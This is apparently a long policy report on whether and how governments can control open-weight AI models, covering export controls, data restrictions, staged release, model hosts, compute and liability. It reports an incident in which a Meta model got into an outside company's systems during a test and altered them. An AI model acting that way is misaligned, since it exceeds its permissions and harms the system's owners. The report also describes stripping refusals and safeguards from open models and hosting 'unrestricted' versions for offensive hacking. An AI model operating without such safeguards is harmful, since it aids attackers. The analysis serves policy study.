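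The main historical example is encryption, which the American government once classed as a munition and restricted for export. Gomes says the policy failed because anyone could copy the code. According to a history by the think tank New America, the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a tool for encrypting files and email, in 1991. Two years later the White House proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the government obtain the keys. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that the chip would work when people could use PGP instead, an early form of the displacement argument.

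The export controls still lasted for years. Hagemann (2015), in *The Crypto Wars Are Here Again*, dates the first relaxation to 1996, and New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history* says that by the end of the decade policymakers had endorsed strong encryption for its benefits to the economy, internet security and civil liberties. So they changed course partly because they saw those benefits, and not only because they couldn't contain encryption. AI also differs from encryption in that few organisations can train a leading model, whereas Zimmermann could build PGP on published mathematics. A government can't recall weights already public, but it has far fewer developers to deal with before the next release than it did with encryption.

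Gomes's other cases support displacement less directly:

- The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which dozens of countries coordinate export controls, works reasonably well for physical goods and less well for software, according to Gomes, who gives no figures.
- American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips in about seven months. This proves that people evade controls, but not how many chips the controls kept out.
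- In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that staff were using public AI tools their employers had banned. That is displacement, but in response to office rules, and often presumably towards hosted services whose operators can still see the requests.
- DeepSeek built R1 despite American limits on chip exports. Nobody had restricted open models, so R1 is evidence that a determined rival can catch up, not that users moved.

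The smuggling case also counts against Gomes's own remedy, building controls into AI chips. Gomes answers that door locks are worth having even though they don't stop every burglar, but supporters of restricting weights can make the same argument.

*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites better evidence from a study by Ernest Liu and three other economists of a 2007 American rule that limited certain exports to China. Imports of the controlled goods fell at first, but the rule also encouraged substitutes, as the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in those technologies.

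Events in 2026 give the argument mixed support. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* points out that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the American order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days. But Zhipu must have been developing the model before the order, and R Street gives no figures for customers who switched. Its stronger example is that, while Anthropic was limiting access to Mythos Preview, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models in parallel. They were searching programs in which Mythos had already found flaws, which may have made the task easier, but limiting access to Mythos had clearly not stopped others from finding such flaws.

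A restriction can be useful even if some people evade it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that people usually get weights from a model host or run them on rented computers, and American law can reach both. If models that failed a safety assessment were banned, some people would still use them illegally, but ordinary companies would not. Governments ban guns and child abuse images on the same reasoning, although some people break those laws. For suppliers abroad, MacCarthy sees no solution except cooperation with other countries, above all China.

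This reply works best for ordinary users, who are not the main worry. A person planning mass murder might well seek out an illegal copy. However, the displacement argument overstates how much visibility could be lost, because nobody can see what people do with a model on their own computers even now. Use through American cloud companies and inference providers is most at risk of moving out of sight.

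### Stopping harm outside the model

A model produces text, pictures or code, and the user usually has to act on that output before anyone gets hurt. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that society should put much of its protection at that later step. Banks can block payments, platforms can remove posts, security companies can fix flaws, and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can control the ingredients of weapons. These controls work whether the criminal used an open model, a closed one or none.

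How well the argument works depends on the harm. The table extends AI Frontiers' examples to other cases.

| Harm | Who could stop it | What gets past them |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Banks, payment companies, mail providers | Payments that a deceived victim approves |
| Propaganda campaigns | Social media platforms | Private messages, and platforms that choose not to act |
| Attacks on software | Developers who repair the flaw | Systems whose owners install repairs late or never |
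| Bombs | Sellers of precursor chemicals | Ingredients with many ordinary uses |
| Engineered viruses | DNA manufacturers | Orders to suppliers that don't screen, and older benchtop machines |
| Plant toxins | Almost nobody | The raw material grows in gardens |
| Synthetic abuse images | Platforms, once somebody shares them | Images that stay on the maker's computer |
| Repression by a state | Nobody within that state's control | Nearly everything |

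The argument applies best to fraud. Banks see the payment, lose money or customers if they miss too much fraud, and can learn from each failure. With engineered viruses, misuse can really be stopped at only one point, where safeguards still have gaps, and a single failure could be catastrophic.

Stout applies the idea to hosted models, where Stout thinks the company providing access may be what economists call the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. The company sees accounts, payments and patterns of requests, so Stout would "police the API" and leave the weights alone. This wouldn't affect copies on people's own machines, but Stout regards open models as part of the defence. A $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, whereas a free local model could check messages for fraud or review security logs, much as Hugging Face used GLM-5.2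 after its breach.

Amodei doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. If the materials really were widely available, they would not be the bottleneck that the argument for wide access depends on.

Bottlenecks also let more people through when more people can reach them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year try to order dangerous DNA and screening stops 95% of them, so five succeed. If better models raise the number of capable attempts to 1,000, the same screening lets 50 through. To hold the number at five, it would have to stop 99.5%. Safeguards on the model and at the bottleneck therefore work best together. AI Frontiers agrees that developers should filter their training data and train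 models to refuse harmful requests, and objects only to making the model the primary defence.

The case against restricting open models rests partly on the premise that even the best models give bad actors only negligible advantages. That premise was easier to defend in August 2025 than a year later, when anyone could download GLM-5.3, which can build complete software attacks by itself.

### Who decides who may use AI?

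If most work comes to need AI, whoever controls access to it gains power over everyone else. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing this concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers and small businesses have to rent their tools from a few companies. Signatories of the industry letter add that a few closed models would become single points of failure.

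Opponents of restrictions can point to the American order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the order only required a licence for use by foreigners, but Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time. A downloaded model would have kept working.

Political dissidents have more at stake. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), Alex Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, imagines a woman planning a protest under a hostile government. If she uses a hosted model, the operator can read her plans, and a government can demand them. She also may not have a bank card that the operator accepts. A model on her own laptop avoids both problems. Gladstein admits that local models powerful enough for this are at an early stage,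 and that those small enough for a phone can't yet run the assistants activists need. Hostile governments can download the same models, and OpenAI has found a Chinese surveillance tool believed to run on Llama.

Some developers remove refusals from models as a matter of principle. Eric Hartford, who has published many such models, defended the practice in a 2023 essay, *Uncensored Models*. He objected that popular models carried the values of the American companies that trained them, and that refusals got in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it. He argued that people should decide what their own computers do, and that anyone who wants a model with different values needs to start with one that doesn't have somebody else's built in. An unrestricted model can therefore be a basis for other people's safeguards.

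The novelist's case is strong because refusing the request protects nobody. But owning the computer doesn't settle what the owner may do to other people, and Hartford's argument is much weaker for instructions on spreading a virus. A developer could meet much of the objection by training the model to refuse fewer requests and leaving out a narrow body of dangerous knowledge that very few novelists need.

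States and companies want independence for more practical reasons. A firm that runs its own model keeps its data in-house and does not depend on one supplier's prices. Gomes cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance. A ministry elsewhere can't train a leading model, but it can download one and adapt it to its own language and laws. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a "third stack" that middle powers could build on open models and varied hardware, though they would have to agree on standards and pool their purchasing.

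*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) challenges the hope that open models will make countries independent. Weights give a country real control over only one layer of its AI, and it still needs chips, data centres, trained engineers and, before long, a newer model. The "sovereign" AI that Malaysia announced in 2025 was DeepSeek's model running on Huawei's chips, and the government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma compares this with the Chinese telephone networks that developing countries bought on cheap credit and then could not easily replace.

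Even so, a country that holds a model's weights can't lose access to that model, and Sharma accepts that switching to another is still fairly easy. But the model soon becomes outdated, and the country then depends on a foreign company to release a newer one for free. The independence that open models provide is therefore valuable mainly while several companies keep releasing them.

### Responsibility follows control

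When harm occurs, it seems fair to blame whoever could have prevented it. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the free website software Drupal, bases a system of regulation on this idea in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). One company usually controls a hosted model, but control of an open-weight model is split among several parties, and Buytaert gives each party duties that match what it controls. Developers are responsible for testing and for the decision to release. Model hosts are responsible for showing where files came from and whether they are intact. Companies that build products are responsible for what the AI can access and which actions need human approval, and users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

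Buytaert compares this with road safety, where no single rule has to prevent every accident. Manufacturers certify their cars, drivers pass a test, and in many American states a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable if that customer then causes a crash.

Blocking a release would be a last resort. A government should do it only with clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

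1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other tools? Catastrophic means mass casualties or systemic damage on a comparable scale, not ordinary fraud or abuse.
2. Would blocking the release meaningfully reduce the danger, instead of shifting access to another country or channel?

As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model met the first condition, but thought one eventually would.

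The principle places a heavier duty on developers than its defenders usually acknowledge. When a criminal runs a model at home, no product builder or operator is involved, and the law can punish the criminal only afterwards. The developer had the last chance to prevent the harm, when it published the weights. Buytaert concedes this when describing the strongest argument for restriction, that release may be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control.

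MacCarthy would therefore judge the model before asking how the developer plans to distribute it. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. The previous version, a closed model, had got into an outside company's systems during a test and altered them. MacCarthy argues that it would make no sense to exempt the new version from testing on the grounds that anyone could download it.

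Buytaert's second question can lead governments to allow a danger they could have prevented by acting together. Suppose developers in two countries are about to release equally dangerous models. Each government can truthfully say that blocking its own developer's release would achieve little, because the other model would come out anyway, so both models pass the test. The question is a sensible guide for a country acting alone, but that country should also ask whether it could get others to join it.

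Almost everyone in this debate accepts some testing before release. Amodei wants it mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. AI Frontiers would accept outside evaluations and a documented release decision "if necessary". If a model tests badly, MacCarthy would ban it, while AI Frontiers would restrict it only if nothing less burdensome could reduce an unacceptable risk.

### What the two sides actually dispute

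Much of the disagreement comes down to three questions of fact.

The argument for openness is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology because people can sometimes build defences very quickly in software, even though cybersecurity is where open models have advanced most visibly. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the maintainers of Linux disclosed 442 flaws, probably found with AI, in three days in July. But users are safe only once they install the repairs, and a published repair also shows attackers where to look. GLM-5.3 has already turned Firefox fixes into attacks before the fixes reached users. Defences in biology take longer. The first covid vaccines won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was extraordinarily quick, and much of the world waited far longer for a dose.

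**Would other countries release equivalent models anyway?** The Atlantic Council notes that the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese laboratories. By Raschka's figures for 3 December, the best American open-weight model was 84 days behind the best Chinese one. The best open model would therefore have been just as good if American developers had published nothing. Losing the Chinese releases instead would have set it back by at most 84 days, assuming that the American model didn't depend on Chinese ones. These figures measure general ability rather than danger.

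Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could stop Chinese releases. So far it has evidently judged the risks acceptable, and open models bring Chinese companies attention and customers. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's position, because it already watches the internet so closely, but thinks that cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. Uren reports that Beijing is considering export limits on new weights and expects the supply of powerful open models to shrink. The claim that Chinese companies will release open models anyway is therefore a prediction about a government that has not yet decided, and American policy might influence its decision.

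*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August 2025 four leading laboratories disclosed models whose biological expertise often exceeded that of human experts. Nobody has established whether that expertise would let an amateur cause a pandemic. AI Frontiers would not restrict a general technology on such uncertain evidence. Amodei wants developers to look for the evidence before release.

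A developer can still publish a model after waiting six months but can't undo its release, which is some reason for caution. However, waiting protects people only if nobody else releases a similar model in the meantime, and it keeps the model from activists, companies and security teams who could have used it.

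## What can still be enforced when weights are open?

A developer that keeps a model on its own service while deciding whether to publish the weights is using an enforced safeguard, because everyone has to use the model through that service. Other organisations can also refuse access to what they provide, including laboratories that produce training data and companies that rent out computers. The table covers the stages from training a model to using it.

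| Point | Who could act | On what authority | Can anyone still download the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Laboratories, research funders, governments | Access agreements, grant conditions, legislation | Usually |
| Staged release | The developer | Its own decision, or a government's condition | Yes, after the last stage |
| Verified downloads | The developer or a trusted archive | A contract with each recipient | No |
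| Capability tiers | An independent evaluator | A law that would first have to pass | Only in the lower tiers |
| Distribution | The model host | Its content policy | Yes, but perhaps from fewer places |
| Paid use | Inference providers, cloud companies | Their terms of service | Yes |
| Trade | Governments | Export law | Yes, if the controls cover only chips |
| After a harm | Courts | Liability law | Yes |

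### Controlling the data

A developer can filter dangerous biology data out of a model's training set, but someone who has the weights and can obtain that data can train the model on it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) therefore proposes restricting access to the data.

Their evidence comes partly from Evo 2, a model trained on genomes instead of text. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the model did badly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then trained it further on sequences from human viruses. It became better at predicting other such sequences and which variants of the covid virus would escape immunity.

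The proposal has five levels. Most biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 1 would cover the genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect complex organisms, and the provider would log who used them. Level 4 would cover laboratory results on altered viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than the natural ones. Researchers would work with data at the two highest levels in a trusted research environment, a locked-down computer system where they run their code and staff check whatever leaves. Staff would not let out the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data, so nobody could publish them.

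Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, and the scientists could appeal. The rules would bind private laboratories as well as publicly funded ones. If Congress did nothing, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could impose a version of these rules on the scientists it funds, but that would leave out the private laboratories that the new DNA screening policy also misses.

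Even the full version would leave a lot uncontrolled. It would apply only to newly created data, and some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the top levels protect. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the scheme if sequences turn out to be enough. Foreign laboratories could also publish data that American laboratories would be barred from publishing. Data controls would do little in cybersecurity, where much of the useful training material is ordinary software.

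Still, this is the only measure here that could make open release easier to justify. If attackers can't get the data they need to retrain a model, its developer has less reason to keep the weights private.

### Hosted first, open later

In a staged release, the developer offers the model through its own service before publishing the weights. During that time, the developer can see how people try to misuse the model, outside experts can test it, and software companies can fix the flaws the model finds in their software. The release is still open if the developer eventually publishes the weights.

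Moonshot announced the deadline for Kimi K3.1 Pro at the start, which left little room to act on anything it learned. It had published the weights of the earlier Kimi K3 despite a warning from the British and American institutes about attacks on company networks. A staged release protects people only if a bad result at one stage can stop the next, so somebody has to decide in advance which result would be bad enough.

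A hosted trial also can't show what the model could do after people modify it, so the developer still needs worst-case tests like OpenAI's for gpt-oss. An attacker can also wait until the weights are released.

### Downloads for verified researchers

In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) would keep open release for most models. For a model that crosses a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, they suggest letting only researchers with verified credentials download the weights. They base this on dbGaP, the US government's archive of studies on genes and disease, and UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data from half a million volunteers. Both require researchers to apply for access and, if approved, to keep the data secure.

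Giving weights only to approved researchers falls between open release and hosted access. Most people can't get the weights, but each approved researcher has a complete copy, and the developer cannot watch what they do with it. The arrangement therefore depends on how the recipients behave. Meta tried something similar in February 2023, when it gave the first Llama model to researchers who applied. About a week later, the weights were circulating on a public forum.

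A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. If each of n recipients independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance of at least one leak is then about 5% for 50 recipients and 63% for 1,000. A leak from a health archive harms the volunteers, but when a model leaks, anyone who finds the file can use its abilities. An archive's leak rate may therefore be tolerable for medical records and far too high for a dangerous model.

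Özcan and colleagues also recommend sandboxes, where researchers experiment with a model without getting the raw weights. This removes the risk of a leak by an approved researcher and restores the operator's control, but it amounts to hosted access. Both arrangements cost money to run, and applicants may wait a long time. The NIH, which runs dbGaP, can take months to decide on a request for genetic data, and Bloomfield and colleagues report complaints that some of its decisions seem arbitrary and are hard or impossible to appeal.

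### Access by tier

Developers make the decisions in both of those schemes. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose giving those decisions to an outside body, such as a national AI safety institute, which would sort AI systems into three tiers.

Tier 1 is for learning. Its models would be deliberately limited in ability, and anyone could download them anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development. Its weaker models might have open weights under a licence that restricts their use, while stronger ones might require registration, proof of identity and monitoring. Tier 3 is for the most capable systems. Their weights would stay private, and only vetted organisations could use them, through a service that records who did what.

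The evaluator would look at a system's ability, how far it acts without human supervision, the field it works in, and its declared purpose together with the evidence that it is safe. The system would then go into the highest tier that any of these indicates, so a developer could not get a powerful model into Tier 1 by calling it educational. Kimi K3, which completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network by itself, would probably fall in Tier 3 for its autonomy alone.

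The boundary between Tier 2 and Tier 3 would be hard to apply. Toh and Jain describe Tier 3 models as being at or near the frontier, but also want tests of dangerous abilities to settle most cases at the boundary. These two criteria will conflict over time, because a model that can help make a weapon can still do so after better models are released. If the boundary moves with the frontier, dangerous models will fall into the open tiers, but if it stays fixed, more and more new models will be too capable to publish.

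The evaluator would also check whether a model's safeguards survive an attempt to train them away. If they don't, the model would get the narrowest access its tier allows, or move up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence. But Hossain and colleagues removed the safeguards from all 21 open-weight models they altered, so this test might move almost every open-weight model up a tier.

Under the proposal, countries would cooperate through a body that sets standards for access to AI, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. The comparison shows the limits of this approach, because the same organisation standardised robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore. A standards body can publish good criteria, but it takes a government to stop a developer that doesn't want to follow them, and a foreign developer has to be stopped by its own government.

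### Model hosts

Once the weights are public, the host is the first company that can refuse to distribute them. Hugging Face forbids content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a copy of the policy kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. The site may act immediately on clear violations.

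Hugging Face's enforcement has been patchier. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) relays the findings of a November 2026 review of the site by the publication Transformer. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their refusals removed. In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its developer openly marketed for offensive cyber operations. But the same developer's other "unrestricted" models stayed up, including a GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another developer's version also stayed up, although its description claimed that it had successfully produced ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes in tests.

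The policy may not forbid all of these. A model without refusals can write malicious code, but it can also write a crime novel, and it does neither until a user asks. The clearest breach is a page that advertises attacks, but an uploader can avoid that by rewriting the description without changing the weights, so the host's rule partly depends on uploaders being candid.

Hugging Face could test the models instead. It hosts more than three million, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. If automatically testing a model with harmful requests cost $5 (a made-up figure), testing all of them would cost more than $15 million. The site already works with a company whose software scans uploads for hidden malicious code and similar flaws, and Özcan and colleagues credit this service with finding problems in thousands of models. The scans protect people who download a model,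 but not the people those downloaders might attack with it.

Deciding what to do with models that fail is harder. Alan Woodward, a security expert quoted by 何, thinks Hugging Face should discuss its policy, but he also considers unrestricted models useful to defenders investigating flaws. The creator of a popular tool for removing refusals says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. A host could require identification before people download such models. This would inconvenience researchers much less than removal, but it would also do less to stop criminals, because only one person needs to copy the file elsewhere.

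Hugging Face currently relies partly on its users to notice problems. According to its *Moderation* page, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. That is good for openness, but fear of reporting others openly helped undermine Princeton's honour code.

Removal also works badly if other hosts have looser rules. In 2025 payment companies pressed the model-sharing site Civitai into banning models that imitate real people, which some users had used to make nonconsensual pornography. Civitai gave the uploaders a short time before it removed the files. Users organised on Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face, where 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found them. The payment companies had more influence over Civitai than any safety rule did, but that influence did not extend to other hosts.

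The main host, Hugging Face, may soon have a new owner. In September 2026 the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. In his announcement, he said Nvidia can help improve safety and model evaluation, but he didn't mention the content policy. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a Justice Department inquiry into whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. As of 4 December the deal had not closed, and completion was planned for the first half of 2027, according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026).

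Nvidia could easily pay for better screening on Hugging Face, but it has reasons to keep the selection wide, because it earns money when people run models on its chips and is the largest contributor of open models to the site. The purchase might also give American officials more influence over Hugging Face, because Nvidia needs American licences to export some of its chips. Neither company has suggested that this will happen.

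### Companies that run the model for others

An inference provider is in a stronger position than a host because it handles every request. But some companies sell the absence of controls.

At the end of August 2026, the start-up Abliteration launched a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, for customers who wanted help with offensive cybersecurity. The company says its models will not write text about child sexual abuse or self-harm (商傳媒, 2026, *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型*), so it can restrict them and chose to allow hacking. It introduced a cheaper version in October, in the same week that researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*). No federal policy required AI developers to include particular safeguards, so Abliteration's own terms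 were the only rules that applied.

A cloud company that rents out bare machines knows less about what its customers run, but it can check who they are and how they pay. People who work on the governance of computing power often call for "know your customer" rules like those for banks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such rules, along with a worldwide register of chips, in a plan for halting the training of dangerous models.

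Rules designed to regulate training would miss most misuse of a finished model. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁰ operations a second as a typical threshold for the capacity of a group of chips. A high-end AI chip manages very roughly 10¹⁵, so eight of them fall short of the threshold by a factor of more than 10,000. Yet those eight chips can run a very capable model, and at an assumed $3 an hour for each chip, running them for a weekend would cost about $1,150. Toh and Jain cite a team that removed the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200 of computing. To catch such uses, cloud companies would have to check even their small customers, and customers could still rent chips in a country that requires no checks.

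### A model too big for a home computer

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer publishes a dangerous model with a trillion parameters. The computer has to hold the weights in memory to run it at a reasonable speed. The memory needed, in gigabytes, is

parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Suppose an enthusiast's home computer can devote 125 gigabytes to a model. For now, anyone without far more expensive equipment has to rent computing power, so the checks at cloud companies and inference providers apply.

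The checks bind until home computers catch up. If the memory that people can afford doubles every D years, the wait is

D × log₂(memory needed ÷ 125).

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. It usually reduces ability only slightly down to about four bits per weight, and more below that. Somebody could also train a smaller model to imitate the original, though the copy would probably be worse at some things.

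| Version of the model | Memory needed | Wait if memory doubles every two years | Wait if it doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 8 years | 12 years |
| 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 6 years | 9 years |
| 4 bits | 500 GB | 4 years | 6 years |
| 4 bits, with a quarter of the parameters | 125 GB | None | None |

Cheaper hardware halves the remaining need every two or three years, and a good compression method can halve it in an afternoon. The wait grows if memory becomes more expensive, as it sometimes does. But the smaller model in the last row doesn't have to be a copy of the large one or come from the same developer. Once any model that fits on a home computer can do the same dangerous things, the checks on the large one no longer matter.

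Checks on rented machines may stay effective longer against automated cyberattacks than against questions about weapons, because the attacks can require far more tokens. A home computer can run a model that doesn't fit in its memory by reading the weights from disk, but only very slowly. At one token a second, it would produce 86,400 tokens a day, more than enough for a set of written instructions. An AI agent that needed ten million tokens to break into a network would take nearly four months. The checks are least effective against a well-funded group, which can buy the hardware on the day the weights are released.

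### Export controls and chips

The American government used export law to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, then lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026). The government had that leverage because Anthropic could switch the models off. A developer that had published its model's weights could not have done so, which is why Khawam argues that export controls on open-weight models can work only at the right chokepoints.

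A government could require developers to obtain a licence before they release a model's weights. Gomes notes that an American rule of January 2025 covered the weights of certain closed models but excluded those that a developer had made public. Extending such a rule to open models would mean checking the identity of everyone who downloads them. The online legal forum Just Security objects that this would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

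A licensing system for weights might also be unconstitutional. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export restrictions on encryption software, and a federal court treated his source code as protected speech. Nobody knows whether judges would say the same about weights, which people can't read as they can read code. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free speech protections regardless. Where other kinds of speech have required a licence, American courts have required quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. Under the same rules, a regulator could not delay a decision on weights indefinitely.

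Governments can also control the chips. Export limits make it harder for rivals to train the next model, but they don't affect weights that are already public, which people can run on chips they already own. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe restrictions built into the hardware: a ceiling on how much computing a chip can do, a licence it needs to keep working, and a limit on which other chips it can connect to. These mostly target large training runs. A lock on which models a chip may run would come closer to controlling use, but it would require every owner to accept a computer that checks what they do with it. None of these restrictions would affect chips already in people's homes, and Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that many of the mechanisms they describe, especially the hardware ones, aren't ready.

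### Liability

Courts can act only after the damage, but the prospect of paying for it might make a developer more careful beforehand. Nobel and colleagues find that American law is currently bad at encouraging this care when models are open. Courts generally don't award damages in negligence cases for purely financial losses, and open-source licences almost always disclaim responsibility. A developer can also argue that it had no control over what others did with the weights. As a result, publishing a dangerous model may carry less legal risk than running it as a service, even though publication can't be reversed.

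Suppose that criminals injure patients by shutting down a hospital's equipment, using code from a model that a hobbyist merged from three others. Because the injuries are physical, the rule about financial losses wouldn't block the patients' claim. They would still have to show which model wrote the code, although the criminals may have deleted it. They would then have to trace that model to its parents, which patchy public records can make difficult. Finally, they would have to persuade a court that one parent's developer caused the harm and was still responsible despite what the hobbyist and the criminals did. The hobbyist might be easier to blame but probably couldn't pay damages.

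Openness about safety can count against a developer, because an injured person can use published test results and internal records as evidence that the developer knew of a danger. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise keeping them private. Nobel and colleagues suggest combining stricter liability for recklessly releasing high-risk components with legal protection for developers who disclose what they know. They worry that stricter rules would drive out volunteers and small teams, who can't afford a lawsuit, and leave the field to large companies. A rule limited to catastrophic abilities would leave most small teams unaffected, because few of them can train a model with such abilities.

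A court might instead hold a host liable for misuse that it could have foreseen and prevented. Hosts are easier to find than anonymous uploaders, they have money, and unlike the original developer, they still control the page from which people download the file. Nobel and colleagues warn that such liability could discourage companies from providing an essential service. The risk would be smaller if a host became liable only after failing to respond to a report about a particular model, but a host that feared lawsuits might then remove anything that anyone complained about.

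## What have governments required so far?

Most proposed controls on open weights are not law. In early December 2026, no general rule in the United States, the European Union or China required a developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights. The rules in force mostly apply to companies that run AI services or require developers to publish documents. The table lists the main measures, including some that are only recommendations or plans.

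| Measure | Whom it covers | Voluntary? | Who enforces it | Does it reach downloaded copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US advice on open weights, 2024 | Federal agencies | Advice only | Nobody | No |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Developers of leading closed models | Yes, formally | Nobody directly | No |
| US export order, June 2026 | Anthropic | No | Commerce Department | No, it covered two hosted models |
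| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | Yes | The companies and their auditors | No |
| House report, November 2026 | Nobody yet | Recommendations only | Congress or agencies would have to act | It would limit some organisations' use |
| Disclosure plan, reported November 2026 | American companies that use Chinese models | No, but nobody has adopted it | Undecided | It would make known users name their models |
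| California's frontier AI law | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | No | State attorney general | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | No, from January 2027 | State attorney general and a new state office | No |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | No | European Commission | No, but the Commission can make a developer stop distributing a model |
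| China's generative AI rules | Companies that offer AI services to the public in China | No | Internet regulator and other agencies | Only if a copy runs a public service |

### The advice of 2024

In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department what the government should do about powerful models with public weights. One of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), replied in July 2024. It considered three options: restricting the availability of the weights, monitoring the models while preparing to respond, or accepting and promoting openness. NTIA rejected the first option, which gives the chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* its title. It recommended monitoring, but left open the possibility of restrictions if evidence of serious danger appeared.

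The chapter warns that American restrictions would leave the risks in place if other countries kept publishing similar models. It also points out that a rule aimed at large models would miss some of the worst known harm. The category under discussion began at about ten billion parameters, and offenders make child abuse images with much smaller models.

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights four days after the British and American institutes warned about the model. The monitoring had worked, but its weakness was that nobody had a duty to act on the warning.

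President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept the favourable stance towards open models, which his AI Action Plan encouraged in July.

### A voluntary review that leaves out open models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order states that its section on the framework does not authorise any compulsory licence for publishing a model.

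The test covers only hacking, so a model that was weak at hacking but dangerous in biology might never qualify. Two other parts of the order apply whichever model a criminal uses. The attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and a new clearinghouse coordinates efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. These two parts do the most about downloaded models, because they deal with the attacker and the target.

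The framework built on the order exempts open models, although the order's text does not. Officials showed the framework to AI companies on 4 August. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

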